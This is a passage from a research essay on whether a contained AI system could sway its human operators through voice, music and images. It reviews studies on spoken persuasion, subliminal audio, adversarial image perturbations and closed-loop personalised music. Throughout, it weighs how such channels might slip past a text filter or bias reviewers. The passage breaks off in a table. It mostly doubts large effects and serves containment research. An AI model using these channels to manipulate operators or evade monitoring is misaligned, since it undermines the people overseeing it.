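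Newer work has found similar results. Wittenberg's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, drew on eight survey experiments with more than 20,000 American adults, including the research with Tappin. In a study that questioned people twice, both video and text changed opinions immediately, and the changes were still visible several days later. Political videos attracted more attention than news articles on Facebook, but people in a controlled experiment did not consistently choose video over text. So video may not be much better than text at getting people's attention, either.

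### Spoken persuasion by AI

An AI can make fewer claims in speech than in writing in the same amount of time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI wrote about 1,800 words over six replies. If an AI spoke for half that time at 150 words a minute, it would say about 1,050 words. Spoken AI should therefore be somewhat less persuasive than written AI, unless the voice itself makes up the difference.

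There is little direct evidence comparing voice with text, because large voice trials have mostly compared one voice with another. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a trial with more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not close. Some heard a recorded clip by an AI or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one. The researchers then measured changes in people's stated party preferences. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. A week later the effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

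OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside medium for text. These ratings don't show which medium is more persuasive, because the text trial measured opinions on political topics and had a different design. The model is more than two years old, and text persuasion has improved a great deal since then, so the voice trial is best treated as evidence of what an early voice model could do.

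Researchers have more recently studied which features of a voice matter. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. The agents had the same instructions but were randomly given a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The choice of voice made no overall difference to persuasiveness, although female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

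*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample: 123,946 calls from a sales chatbot, across five field experiments. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday. No voice was best in every case, so a system would need to know something about its listener to choose well.

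*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the smallest of these studies and reports by far the largest effects. It tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin on 36 people. An authoritative tone raised the rate at which people selected the answer it favoured from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, the rate rose from 2.9% to 61.7%, which the paper reports as an increase of more than 2,000%. That percentage means little, because in such a small sample 2.9% may be a single choice. The participants were also comparing artificial voices in a laboratory, where an odd tone is an obvious clue to what the experimenter is studying. An effect this large would be surprising on a real sales call.

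Even so, tone appears to change what people do, and a transcript doesn't record it. If the gentle and flirtatious calls used the same words, a text filter would pass both.

### Music in political advertising

Campaigns use music so much that political advertisements are a good place to study what it adds to a verbal message. In *Striking a Responsive Chord* (2005), the political scientist Ted Brader reported experiments with 286 people in Massachusetts during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor. They watched a news programme with a campaign advertisement in the break. Brader kept the spoken script the same and varied the music and images. A positive script ran either with plain pictures or with uplifting music and colourful images, such as children. A negative script ran with or without tense music and grim, grainy images.

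Uplifting music and images made people more interested in the campaign, more eager to vote and more likely to stay with the candidate they already preferred. Frightening music and images made them rely less on that preference and more open to the advertisement's sponsor. If this carried over to containment, a cheerful soundtrack would tend to reinforce what an engineer already thought, while an unsettling one would be more likely to change her mind.

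Brader changed the music and the pictures together, so his experiments don't show how much of the effect came from the music. Research comparing video with transcripts gives a rough upper limit. The music, voices, faces and editing in political advertisements together raised agreement by only 0.08 standard deviations over a transcript. The music's average share was smaller still, unless some of the other elements made the advertisements less persuasive. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) analysed 59 experiments on real advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message, the sponsor or the audience.

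### Lyrics that encourage generosity

The people in Ziv's experiments did a harmful favour after hearing a song in a language they did not understand, so music can affect listeners' behaviour without their understanding the lyrics. To find out what lyrics contribute, researchers have tested "prosocial" songs, which are about love, sharing and helping.

Hong, Liang and Lu (2023), in *Fill the World with Love*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese students to hear two prosocial songs, two neutral songs, or the prosocial lyrics read aloud. The students then used a website that donates ten grains of rice to the World Food Programme for each vocabulary question they answered correctly, and could stop whenever they liked. A second experiment, with 137 people, played the songs in the background.

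| What people heard | Average donation (grains of rice) |
|---|---|
| Prosocial songs | 506 |
| Prosocial lyrics read aloud | 471 |
| Neutral songs | 305 |
| Prosocial songs in the background | 521 |
| Neutral songs in the background | 307 |

Most of the effect seems to have come from the words. The songs beat the spoken lyrics by 35 grains, with a 95% interval of roughly −26 to 97, so it is unclear whether the music added anything. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter reading words about kindness may create some pressure to be kind, so a group that heard neutral lyrics read aloud would have made the comparison cleaner. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues (2019) in which songs did more than lyrics alone, but its participants read the lyrics silently and only said whether they would help.

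The effects are suspiciously large, at about 1.2 standard deviations in both experiments. Both prosocial songs are famous in China, and one is closely associated with public appeals in times of need, so they may have brought charity to mind in a way a new song could not. Being more generous also took little effort, since the extra 200 grains required answering about 20 more easy questions.

Prosocial songs did less well in *Can music with prosocial lyrics heal the working world?* (2015), in which Karen Niven changed the music that customers heard while on hold to a call centre. She expected songs about helping to make callers less angry, but popular songs with neutral lyrics seemed to work better. Songs about helping may irritate callers who are still waiting for help.

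A text filter can read lyrics like these, but it would have no reason to block them. One of the Chinese songs has a line about the world improving if everyone gives a little love, which breaks no sensible rule. The filter would let such a line through even if it made an engineer more willing to agree to a colleague's request.

### A song with a telephone number

The largest apparent effect of a lyric on real behaviour comes from a song with a specific request. In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", whose title was then the number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (the Lifeline now uses 988). In the song, a person in despair calls the number and finds a reason to go on living.

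In a study of the song for the medical journal *The BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used daily records from 2010 to 2018. They fitted a statistical model to the records from before the release, then compared its predictions with what happened when public attention to the song, measured by the number of Twitter posts, was greatest. These periods totalled 34 days and followed the song's release and its performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammy Awards.

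Over those days the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected (95% interval 6,594 to 13,236), an increase of 6.9%. There were also 245 fewer suicides than expected (36 to 453), a fall of 5.5%. The result for calls is stronger. Calls rose after each of the three events, and most after the MTV performance, which had the longest period of attention. The fall in suicides was not statistically significant for any single event, and the combined fall was no longer significant when the researchers added two smaller bursts of attention, around the release of the video and some news coverage.

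Americans were not randomly assigned to hear the song, and SPRC's *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* cautions that the study does not establish cause. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues adjusted for other events that might have mattered, including celebrity suicides, a controversial television series and the annual suicide prevention week, but they could not separate the song from the publicity around it. News reports and award shows also repeated the Lifeline number, and a public information campaign with the same coverage but no music might have done as well.

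If the song did cause the calls, it influenced only a small part of its audience. Even if the only listeners were the roughly 5.4 million people who watched the MTV performance, there were fewer than two extra calls per thousand listeners. The song also depended on words that anyone could read. It named an action and gave a telephone number for taking it, and a filter looking for instructions or telephone numbers would have found both.

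### Words hidden in sound

A system could try to get round such a filter by hiding the words, for example by playing speech backwards or too quietly for people to notice. The public has worried about both methods for decades.

In the early 1980s, some American campaigners and legislators feared that backward messages on rock records were corrupting listeners. The psychologists John Vokey and Don Read tested the idea in *Subliminal Messages: Between the Devil and the Media* (1985). People who heard backward speech could nearly always tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and could sometimes recognise the language, but they could not tell questions from statements. When they sorted backward messages into five types, such as nursery rhymes, advertisements and satanic messages, they did no better than chance, or one in five.

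People might still absorb a meaning they cannot report. Vokey and Read tested this by playing backward sentences that should have favoured one spelling of an ambiguous word, such as *feat* over *feet*, and then asking listeners to spell it. The sentences had no effect on their spelling.

Vokey and Read picked out stretches of backward speech that happened to resemble English phrases, and most listeners could hear the phrases once someone told them what to listen for. The influence came from the suggestion, which someone had to make in ordinary language. A contained system would also have to tell people what backward message to listen for, and a text filter could check what it told them.

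Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about quiet messages in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes of music or natural sounds that the manufacturers said contained inaudible messages to improve memory or self-esteem. Half of the tapes carried the wrong label, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape. After a month of daily listening, neither kind of tape had the effect its makers claimed, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

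Commercial tapes are an imperfect test because the manufacturers may have made the messages too faint for any ear to detect. Later experiments addressed this by controlling the hidden words. Egermann, Kopiez and Reuter (2006) mixed spoken suggestions into music at a level listeners could not consciously detect, and found no effect on their choices.

*Subliminal Speech Priming* (2005), by Sid Kouider and Emmanuel Dupoux, provides the best evidence that hidden speech can reach the brain at all. They compressed a spoken word and hid it among similar speech-like sounds so listeners could not identify it. When the same word was then played clearly, people recognised it faster, even in a different speaker's voice. The benefit was limited to recognising the word, with no sign that its meaning had any influence. To follow a hidden instruction, listeners would need to combine several such words into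 a sentence, understand it and act on it.

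## What images do to perception, feeling and choice

Hidden changes to pictures have had somewhat stronger effects than hidden speech. They can shift what people report seeing, and in monkeys they can steer the activity of chosen groups of brain cells. The evidence that pictures affect choices comes mostly from content anyone can see, such as better lighting in a photograph of a hotel room.

### How a small change can mislead a machine

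An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a probability for each of several categories, such as "elephant" or "clock". Changing one pixel slightly changes these probabilities slightly, so a computer can calculate how to adjust every pixel to make "clock" more probable. It makes a small adjustment and repeats the calculation, keeping each pixel close to its original value. Red, green and blue intensities usually run from 0 to 255, and changing each pixel's intensities by a few units can be enough to switch the classifier's answer from "elephant" to "clock".

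Perturbations that mislead image classifiers may exploit a weakness that people share. Classifiers learn statistical patterns in photographs, including textures and edges that often accompany a category. If human vision relies on some of the same patterns, adding traces of a clock to a picture of an elephant might push a person slightly towards "clock", even though they still see an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise. Perturbations designed against one classifier often mislead others that work quite differently, which makes an effect on people more plausible.

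### Choosing between near-identical pictures

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested adversarial perturbations on people. In their first experiment, 38 participants saw each picture briefly before a high-contrast pattern replaced it. They chose between the true category, such as dog, and the one the perturbation favoured, such as cat. For comparison, they saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its fit with the picture. Error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones, an effect size of 0.66.

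These changes were large, up to 32 steps per pixel, and may have hidden parts of the dog. Another group had unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs but still made more errors with the real perturbations (13.5% against 8.9%), so obscured detail may account for some of the effect.

Three further experiments removed the time limit and cut the changes to between 2 and 16 steps. On each trial, people saw two near-identical versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a named category. The table uses cats as an example, but the experiments also covered other categories.

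| The two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, in points above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Another object made cat-like, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object made cat-like, and the same object made truck-like | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The task was unusually sensitive to weak influences. Someone who has to say which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat has no good reason to prefer either, so a very faint trace can decide the choice. When people had to name the category of a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps, so the perturbations were not making them see omelettes as cats.

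In the last of the three experiments, with changes of at most 2 steps, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time. A classifier that was not used to design the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. A person's choice carried about 0.001 bits of information about the perturbation, and the classifier's carried 0.40 bits.

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population, because a computer can alter pictures automatically and in any chosen direction. That is possible, but only if the people face decisions as evenly balanced as the choice between two omelettes, and the decisions of an engineer who rejects 99 requests in 100 are not that balanced.

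### How far people and machines agree

Three years earlier, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people and classifiers agree much less than some experiments suggest. They mostly studied "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or static but are confidently labelled by a classifier as, for example, a penguin. Zhou and Firestone (2019) had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than expected by chance.

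Dujmović and colleagues found that this figure depended on a generous definition of agreement. In one test, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and anyone who matched the classifier on as few as two images counted as agreeing with it. About 45% of people guessing at random would have met that standard. The average participant matched the classifier on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance.

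In their own experiments, how often people agreed with the classifier depended on the other labels offered. One image contained an orange curve, and the classifier labelled it a volcano. When the other labels were random, 100 people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%. When the other labels also suited the image, such as "table lamp" for the orange curve, another 100 people chose the classifier's label only 28.5% of the time. People had apparently been making educated guesses from colours and shapes. With a set of images resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance.

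The later experiments with near-identical photographs resolve much of this. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people the same pair of pictures and sometimes asked which was more like a cat, sometimes which was more like a truck. The answers changed with the question, so neither a general preference for one picture nor a convenient set of wrong answers can explain them. People may still have been guessing from superficial features, such as a hint of fur along an edge. That would weaken the case for classifiers as models of human vision, but it would not help an operator, because those features would still have influenced people's choices.

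The objection about the size of the effect still holds. Dujmović and colleagues pointed to an earlier experiment with briefly flashed photographs, in which perturbations reduced people's accuracy by less than 10%, while classifiers misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. The gap between 52% and 85.3% is similar.

### Stronger shifts from robustified networks

How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the network used to design it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used "robustified" networks, which are trained on perturbed pictures until small changes no longer easily mislead them. A perturbation that does change such a network's answer tends to alter features that people also use.

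In the experiments, 119 people recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. With perturbations from a robustified network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation was designed to steer people toward a particular animal, they chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network did not have this targeted effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal when the total change was no larger. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds barely changed how often perturbations disrupted people's answers.

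A rate of 60% conveys about 1 bit per picture if the other answers are spread evenly across the remaining categories. That is roughly nine times the estimate for music with a large effect on mood.

However, the changes were small only compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, which is typically more than four times as large. Spread evenly over the picture, they come to about 20 steps per pixel, more than in any of the choices between near-identical photographs. Gaziv and colleagues found that random noise of this size does not disrupt people's judgements. But they did not ask whether viewers noticed that someone had altered the picture, and participants had to name one of nine animals even if it looked odd.

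For a contained system that can draw anything, drawing a dog is a much simpler way to make people see one than altering a picture of a frog. An ordinary photograph of a dog would convey nearly all of the 3.2 bits that nine categories allow. Altering the frog picture would be useful mainly if the result also had to resemble an original that the operators had already approved.

Robustified networks are also imperfect guides to what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1,008 generated pictures that made pairs of these networks disagree. For example, one network might confidently label a picture a lion and the other confidently label it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

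On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's own answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures on which all ten people agreed.

The test was deliberately severe because the pictures came from a search for the networks' mistakes. On the same pictures, 17 other robustified networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with participants noticeably more often.

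The two sets of results are compatible. This kind of training constrains a network only on images close to natural photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues mostly made limited changes to natural photographs. The further a search moves from ordinary pictures, the more likely it is to find a peculiarity of the network instead of something that affects people. A contained system that could test images only on a network, with no information about how viewers reacted, would have no easy way to tell which it had found.

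### Steering activity in the visual cortex

A picture might also affect the brain without changing what a person reports seeing. The most direct evidence comes from monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used implanted electrodes to record from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. This region is the highest stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

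Each experiment took two days. On the first, the researchers recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, typically at ten sites in the cortex. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network to those recordings and used it to design perturbations for new photographs. A perturbation might be designed to raise activity at one site, or at a chosen combination of sites, without changing activity at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

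The researchers measured the shifts in standard deviations of a site's normal responses to photographs. Four standard deviations cover almost the whole normal range. The typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. One site, which normally produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, averaged 514 when the perturbations targeted it. The method worked about as well on sequences of views taken from smartphone photographs to imitate the way eyes move around a scene. The changes to the images looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers.

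These effects are large, but the experiments did not measure behaviour, so they cannot show that the monkeys saw, felt or did anything different. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this region may correspond to the same perception, so a strong shift in activity could leave perception unchanged. They also speculate that perturbations might affect connected regions such as the amygdala, which is important in emotion. If this happened in people, it would matter a great deal for containment.

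The method also needed recordings from inside the viewer's brain, which no contained system should have. The researchers' model predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so each perturbation has to suit both the picture and the individual viewer. The researchers controlled about ten sites in a region of roughly ten million neurons, and the real effects were weaker than the model had predicted.

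Work on human brains is at an earlier stage. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing brain scans of people looking at natural scenes to build models of regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. The researchers tested the models with image changes, most of them too small for people to see, and noted that the effect of such changes on real brain responses was unknown.

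### Pictures fitted to one viewer

People can disagree about what an ambiguous picture shows, and a system that knew how a particular person tends to see things could use that. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that lay between two numbers, such as 3 and 7. After excluding careless participants, they had judgements of nearly 20,000 digits from 246 people online. A network tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's judgements about five percentage points more accurately than a network tuned to the whole group.

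They then tested 18 people in pairs in a laboratory. Each person judged about 500 digits, and the researchers tuned a network to that person. They used each pair's two networks to generate new digits that one member should see as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. Pairs split between the two intended numbers about 3% more often with the new digits than with the earlier ones. Among these splits, the share in which each person saw the number meant for them rose by about 12%.

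The gains are modest given that they required 500 answers from each person. The digits were also visibly ambiguous, so the experiment shows that researchers can predict and exploit differences in how individuals read ambiguous images, but not that they can make someone misread a clear one.

### Pictures and mood

Psychologists often use pictures to change people's mood, usually by showing a series of photographs already rated by other people for valence and arousal. Joseph and colleagues' overall average for mood induction does not show whether pictures work better than music.

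Music and pictures differ in ways that matter for containment. Music can play for hours while a listener does something else, whereas a still picture has most of its effect while someone is looking at it. A picture's intended effect also tends to be easier to spot. Photographs that reliably upset people show injuries, threats, grief and the like, which a reviewer would recognise at once, while a slow piece in a minor key might pass as pleasant background music. But a viewer takes in a picture in a moment, so there is less time to switch it off.

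Gentler images, such as one of a sunlit room, would attract less suspicion. But they probably affect mood less, and someone who sees the same picture on a wall every day may stop noticing it.

### Edits that make people choose a picture

Visible changes to a picture can affect choice much more than hidden ones. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) started with pictures of products, houses and hotels, and computer-generated images of people as job candidates. An AI image editor made each picture more appealing while keeping the same product, building or person. An AI judge then compared versions and suggested improvements, which the editor applied, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers tried three versions of this process.

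They also ran experiments with 154 people in all. Some chose between original pictures, versions with a single AI edit and fully optimised versions. The table gives the estimated chance that people would choose each kind when it appeared in a pair.

| Search procedure | Original | After one edit | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
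| Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

Most of the gain came from the first edit. Further optimisation clearly helped in only one of the three procedures. A simple instruction to make a picture more appealing may therefore achieve much of the possible gain, at least when human reactions don't guide the optimisation.

An AI judge took the place of human viewers in designing these pictures, and what it preferred also appealed to people. A contained system could do the same without any feedback from listeners or viewers.

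The edits gave hotel rooms plants, warmer lighting and more luxurious furniture, houses better landscaping, and job candidates formal business clothes. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can make an option more useful and so give people a reason to choose it. A viewer who prefers a house because an edited picture shows a well-kept garden is reasoning sensibly but has been deceived. An operator could detect this deception by comparing the picture with the house. The choices were also part of an experiment, so nobody bought a product or hired a candidate.

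### Pictures that support a message

In *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how well images support an explicit request. They collected 28,454 images to accompany 596 messages such as "Do not smoke", about half from the image generator DALL·E and half from a web search. Each image followed one of nine strategies, such as showing that the behaviour is popular or has a good consequence. In South Korea, 2,521 people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the images motivated them to follow the message, and completed questionnaires about their personality and values.

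The average rating was 4.65. Images that appealed to a negative emotion the viewer might feel scored highest, at 5.83, and images that suggested others would think badly of the viewer scored lowest, at 3.73. DALL·E's images scored slightly higher than those from the web. People who already followed the advice gave higher ratings than those who did not (5.0 against 4.3), so high scores may partly reflect prior agreement with the advice.

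Knowing the viewer's personality did little to help predict individual ratings. The correlation between a model's predictions and the actual ratings was 0.23 without any psychological information and 0.25 with information about the person's values, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Kim and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.95 between personality traits and ratings for particular strategies. Those figures presumably come from averages over many people, because a link that strong in individual ratings would have improved the predictions far more.

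Language models then wrote descriptions of pictures tailored to particular viewers. The best model's descriptions averaged 4.77 and the worst model's 4.45, but the predictive model assigned these scores, and no people saw the results. Every language model received the viewer's psychological profile, so there was no comparison with pictures that weren't personalised. The experiment therefore does not show whether personalised images are more persuasive.

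Park and Kim (2025) later analysed the same collection in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, looking for visible features that distinguish persuasive images. They kept 562 cases in which four raters agreed that the image was either very persuasive or very unpersuasive. The odds of a high rating were about 3.4 times greater when the image contained a key object from the message, and 40% lower when it contained readable text. If this holds more widely, a contained system would lose little persuasiveness by leaving words out of its images, and a text filter would then have nothing to check.

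Park and Kim also tested 220 combinations of visual features and viewers' traits or values, and only one showed a reliable interaction. This is partly because they selected images on which everyone agrees, where personality can make little difference. Even so, neither analysis gives much support to the idea that a short personality profile would let a system design an irresistible picture.

### From seeing to believing and acting

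In the experiments, hidden changes to a picture altered people's judgements about what it shows. Changing a belief takes more, because a person usually has other evidence about the matter. Changing what someone does takes more still, because people also consider drawbacks, rules and what their colleagues would say, none of which were involved in the choice between two omelettes.

A perturbation also needs a target that a network can recognise. Classifiers learn from millions of photographs with labels such as "cat", so it is easy to calculate whether a change makes an image more cat-like. Veerabadran and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy. A system could try to find one by training a network on people's ratings of faces. But if that network predicted individual reactions as poorly as the model of persuasive images did,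 the search would mostly exploit the network's errors.

One experiment does show a lasting effect of subtly altered pictures. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught beginners to recognise moth species, skin lesions and tissue samples. A robustified network exaggerated the features that identify each category, for example by enlarging the spots on a moth's wings. It also selected easier pictures for the start of training. On new, unaltered pictures, these learners' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people trained on ordinary pictures.

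The altered pictures therefore changed how people judged pictures they saw later, though choosing easier examples contributed to the gain too. Participants also learned the correct answer after every training picture. The same technique might teach reviewers to look for the wrong features if a contained system supplied both the pictures and the answers, but Talbot and colleagues tested only helpful changes.

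None of these studies shows that a change viewers did not notice altered a belief about the world or a decision with real consequences. The closest evidence on decisions comes from visible edits to images of houses and hotels, where researchers measured choices made in an experiment. For motives, it comes from images supporting messages, whose effects people rated themselves.

A realistic picture of something that never happened would be a more direct way for a system to change a belief than a perturbation, and it might share video's advantage over text in making events seem real. Park and Kim cite public-health research on pictorial warnings by Noar and colleagues (2016) and Brewer and colleagues (2016) as evidence that visible pictures can change real behaviour. Smokers, for example, see the pictures on cigarette packs every time they reach for a cigarette, usually beside a written warning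 that a text filter could read.

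## Music and images fitted to a listener by trial and feedback

People wrote nearly all the music in these experiments for other purposes, such as selling records or entertaining an audience. A piece that an AI system designed purely for its effect on listeners might work better. In listening tests, today's AI-composed music moves people about as much as human music does, or slightly less. How far a system could improve on that depends mostly on what it can learn about listeners' reactions.

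### AI and human music compared

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people the same 14 short video clips with one of three soundtracks. One group of 29 heard human-composed film music chosen to match the emotion of each clip. The other two groups heard music from the generator Stable Audio, made from detailed prompts for one group and from simple emotional ratings for the other.

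Average valence was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.4 and 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. Arousal was higher in the two groups with AI music, at 5.4 and 5.6 compared with 4.9, a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Viewers' pupils were also wider with AI music, which can be a sign of arousal, but skin measurements suggested that the detailed prompts produced the least arousing soundtrack of the three. The difference in arousal ratings is less certain than it looks because the analysis appears to treat each person's 14 ratings as independent. It may also reflect the choice of pieces more than who or what composed them, since the pieces differed between groups. Viewers found the AI soundtracks less familiar, and Fišer and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar music takes more effort to process, which would also widen the pupils.

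Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, asked 152 people to compare two pairs of one-minute instrumental tracks, one pair meant to be calming and the other upbeat. In each pair, the AI generator Suno and a producer at the wellness music company Myndstream had each composed one track from the same brief. Listeners chose the AI track as their favourite 51% of the time and the human track 43%. But they judged the human track better at producing the intended feeling 59% of the time, and the AI track 34%.

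People do not always prefer the music they think affects them most. Of the listeners who had no information about the composers and preferred the upbeat AI track, only a quarter also thought it was the more effective one. The study used only four tracks, so one unusually good or bad piece could explain the result. The researchers generated each AI track once and used it unedited. One of the two researchers works for Myndstream.

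*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and found a similar pattern in other direct comparisons. For example, 283 people recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in human pieces than in Suno's, but recognised grief equally well in both. In a study of Japanese pop, people struggled to tell AI music from human music but judged the human songs more intense.

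Most of these experiments used generators from 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what current systems can do. By 2025, 97% of 9,000 people surveyed by Deezer and Ipsos could not tell AI-generated music from human music, according to Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri.

### When listeners know a machine composed it

The operators of a contained system would know where its music came from, which might make them less responsive to it. Researchers can test this by labelling the same recording as human or AI. In one experiment that He and Sun describe, 120 people watched classical piano performances with identical sound. They liked a performance less, found it less engaging and rated its valence lower when they believed an AI was playing, but their arousal barely changed. In another experiment, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs under both labels. The AI label did not generally lower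 their ratings, and it raised their ratings of positive emotion.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used a much wider range of music, with 76 AI-generated tracks in 15 styles. They told some of their 178 participants that an AI had composed the music and others that it came from film soundtracks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 2.88 with the AI label and 3.18 with the soundtrack label. Adjusting for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, reduced the gap to 0.21 points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.43), which was no longer statistically significant.

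The generator mattered more than the label. Listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's and felt more emotion listening to them. A better generator could therefore more than offset the disadvantage of an honest label.

A label may have more effect on what listeners imagine. Wu and Holmes (2026), a study He and Sun include, found that people imagined fewer stories while listening to instrumental music labelled as AI-composed, whoever had composed it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a separate finding by three economists that people will pay less for AI-generated music when they know its origin, an effect driven mainly by pop listeners. Knowing the source therefore probably offers some protection against influence that works through imagery or admiration, but it should offer little against a sudden crash or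 a fast beat, which raises arousal whoever composed it.

### Human judgement in training

Some music generators already learn from people's reactions before release. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Google DeepMind's model card for Lyria 3 lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" as part of the model's development. A critic is usually another program that scores outputs in place of a person.

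Human judgement has therefore helped shape what Lyria 3 produces. But the card lists this training among its safety measures and does not specify what earned a high score. People may have rewarded music they enjoyed, music that followed the prompt, or music that broke no rules. If they rewarded enjoyment, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's results suggest that the training would not necessarily produce the music with the strongest emotional effect.

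This kind of training is a slow form of listener feedback. It fits the model to the people who gave the ratings, and the result reaches other listeners only when the developer releases a new version. A system that receives reactions during use can adapt to one person within a session.

### Play, measure, update, play again

Suppose a system is trying to make one listener calmer. It plays her a few different tracks and records her reaction to each, such as a rating, a change in heart rate or whether she skipped the track. It then updates a model of her responses, which might predict that slow piano pieces calm her and that strings do not. It plays whatever the model predicts will calm her most, then repeats the process. Occasionally it tries a different kind of track so that it doesn't settle too early on the first thing that worked.

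A system can fit music to a listener without composing any. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) distinguishes systems that choose existing recordings, alter a recording as it plays, convert body signals into notes by a fixed rule, or compose with a trained model. Researchers call any of these systems closed-loop if the listener's current reaction determines what she hears next.

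*MindMelody* (2026) describes a closed-loop system that composes music. It estimates the listener's valence and arousal from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. A language model turns the estimate into a plan for the music, a generator produces the sound, and the system adjusts the music as the EEG changes. In short listening sessions, people rated its music as more helpful than the alternatives.

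The measuring step can easily fail. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) tested a similar loop with only two electrodes on the forehead and concluded that the data did not show successful detection of emotion. When the measurement is poor, the loop still changes the music, but the changes have little to do with how the listener feels.

### A playlist designed to give people chills

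*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback from the brain could increase musical chills, the shivers or goosebumps that some people get from music they love. Each of 24 participants supplied three songs that had given them chills before. They listened to these songs and three chosen by another participant, pressing a key whenever they felt a chill, while earphones recorded EEG from inside the ear.

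The researchers then built two models for each person. One predicted pleasure from the sound of a song. The other used EEG to estimate whether the person was hearing one of their own songs or someone else's, and the researchers treated its output as a measure of pleasure. The first model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts, and the system drew playlists from the top and bottom of the ranking. For half of the playlists, it used the EEG to revise the ranking after each song. The table shows the results for the 20 people in the final analysis. Chill counts are totals over six songs.

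| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
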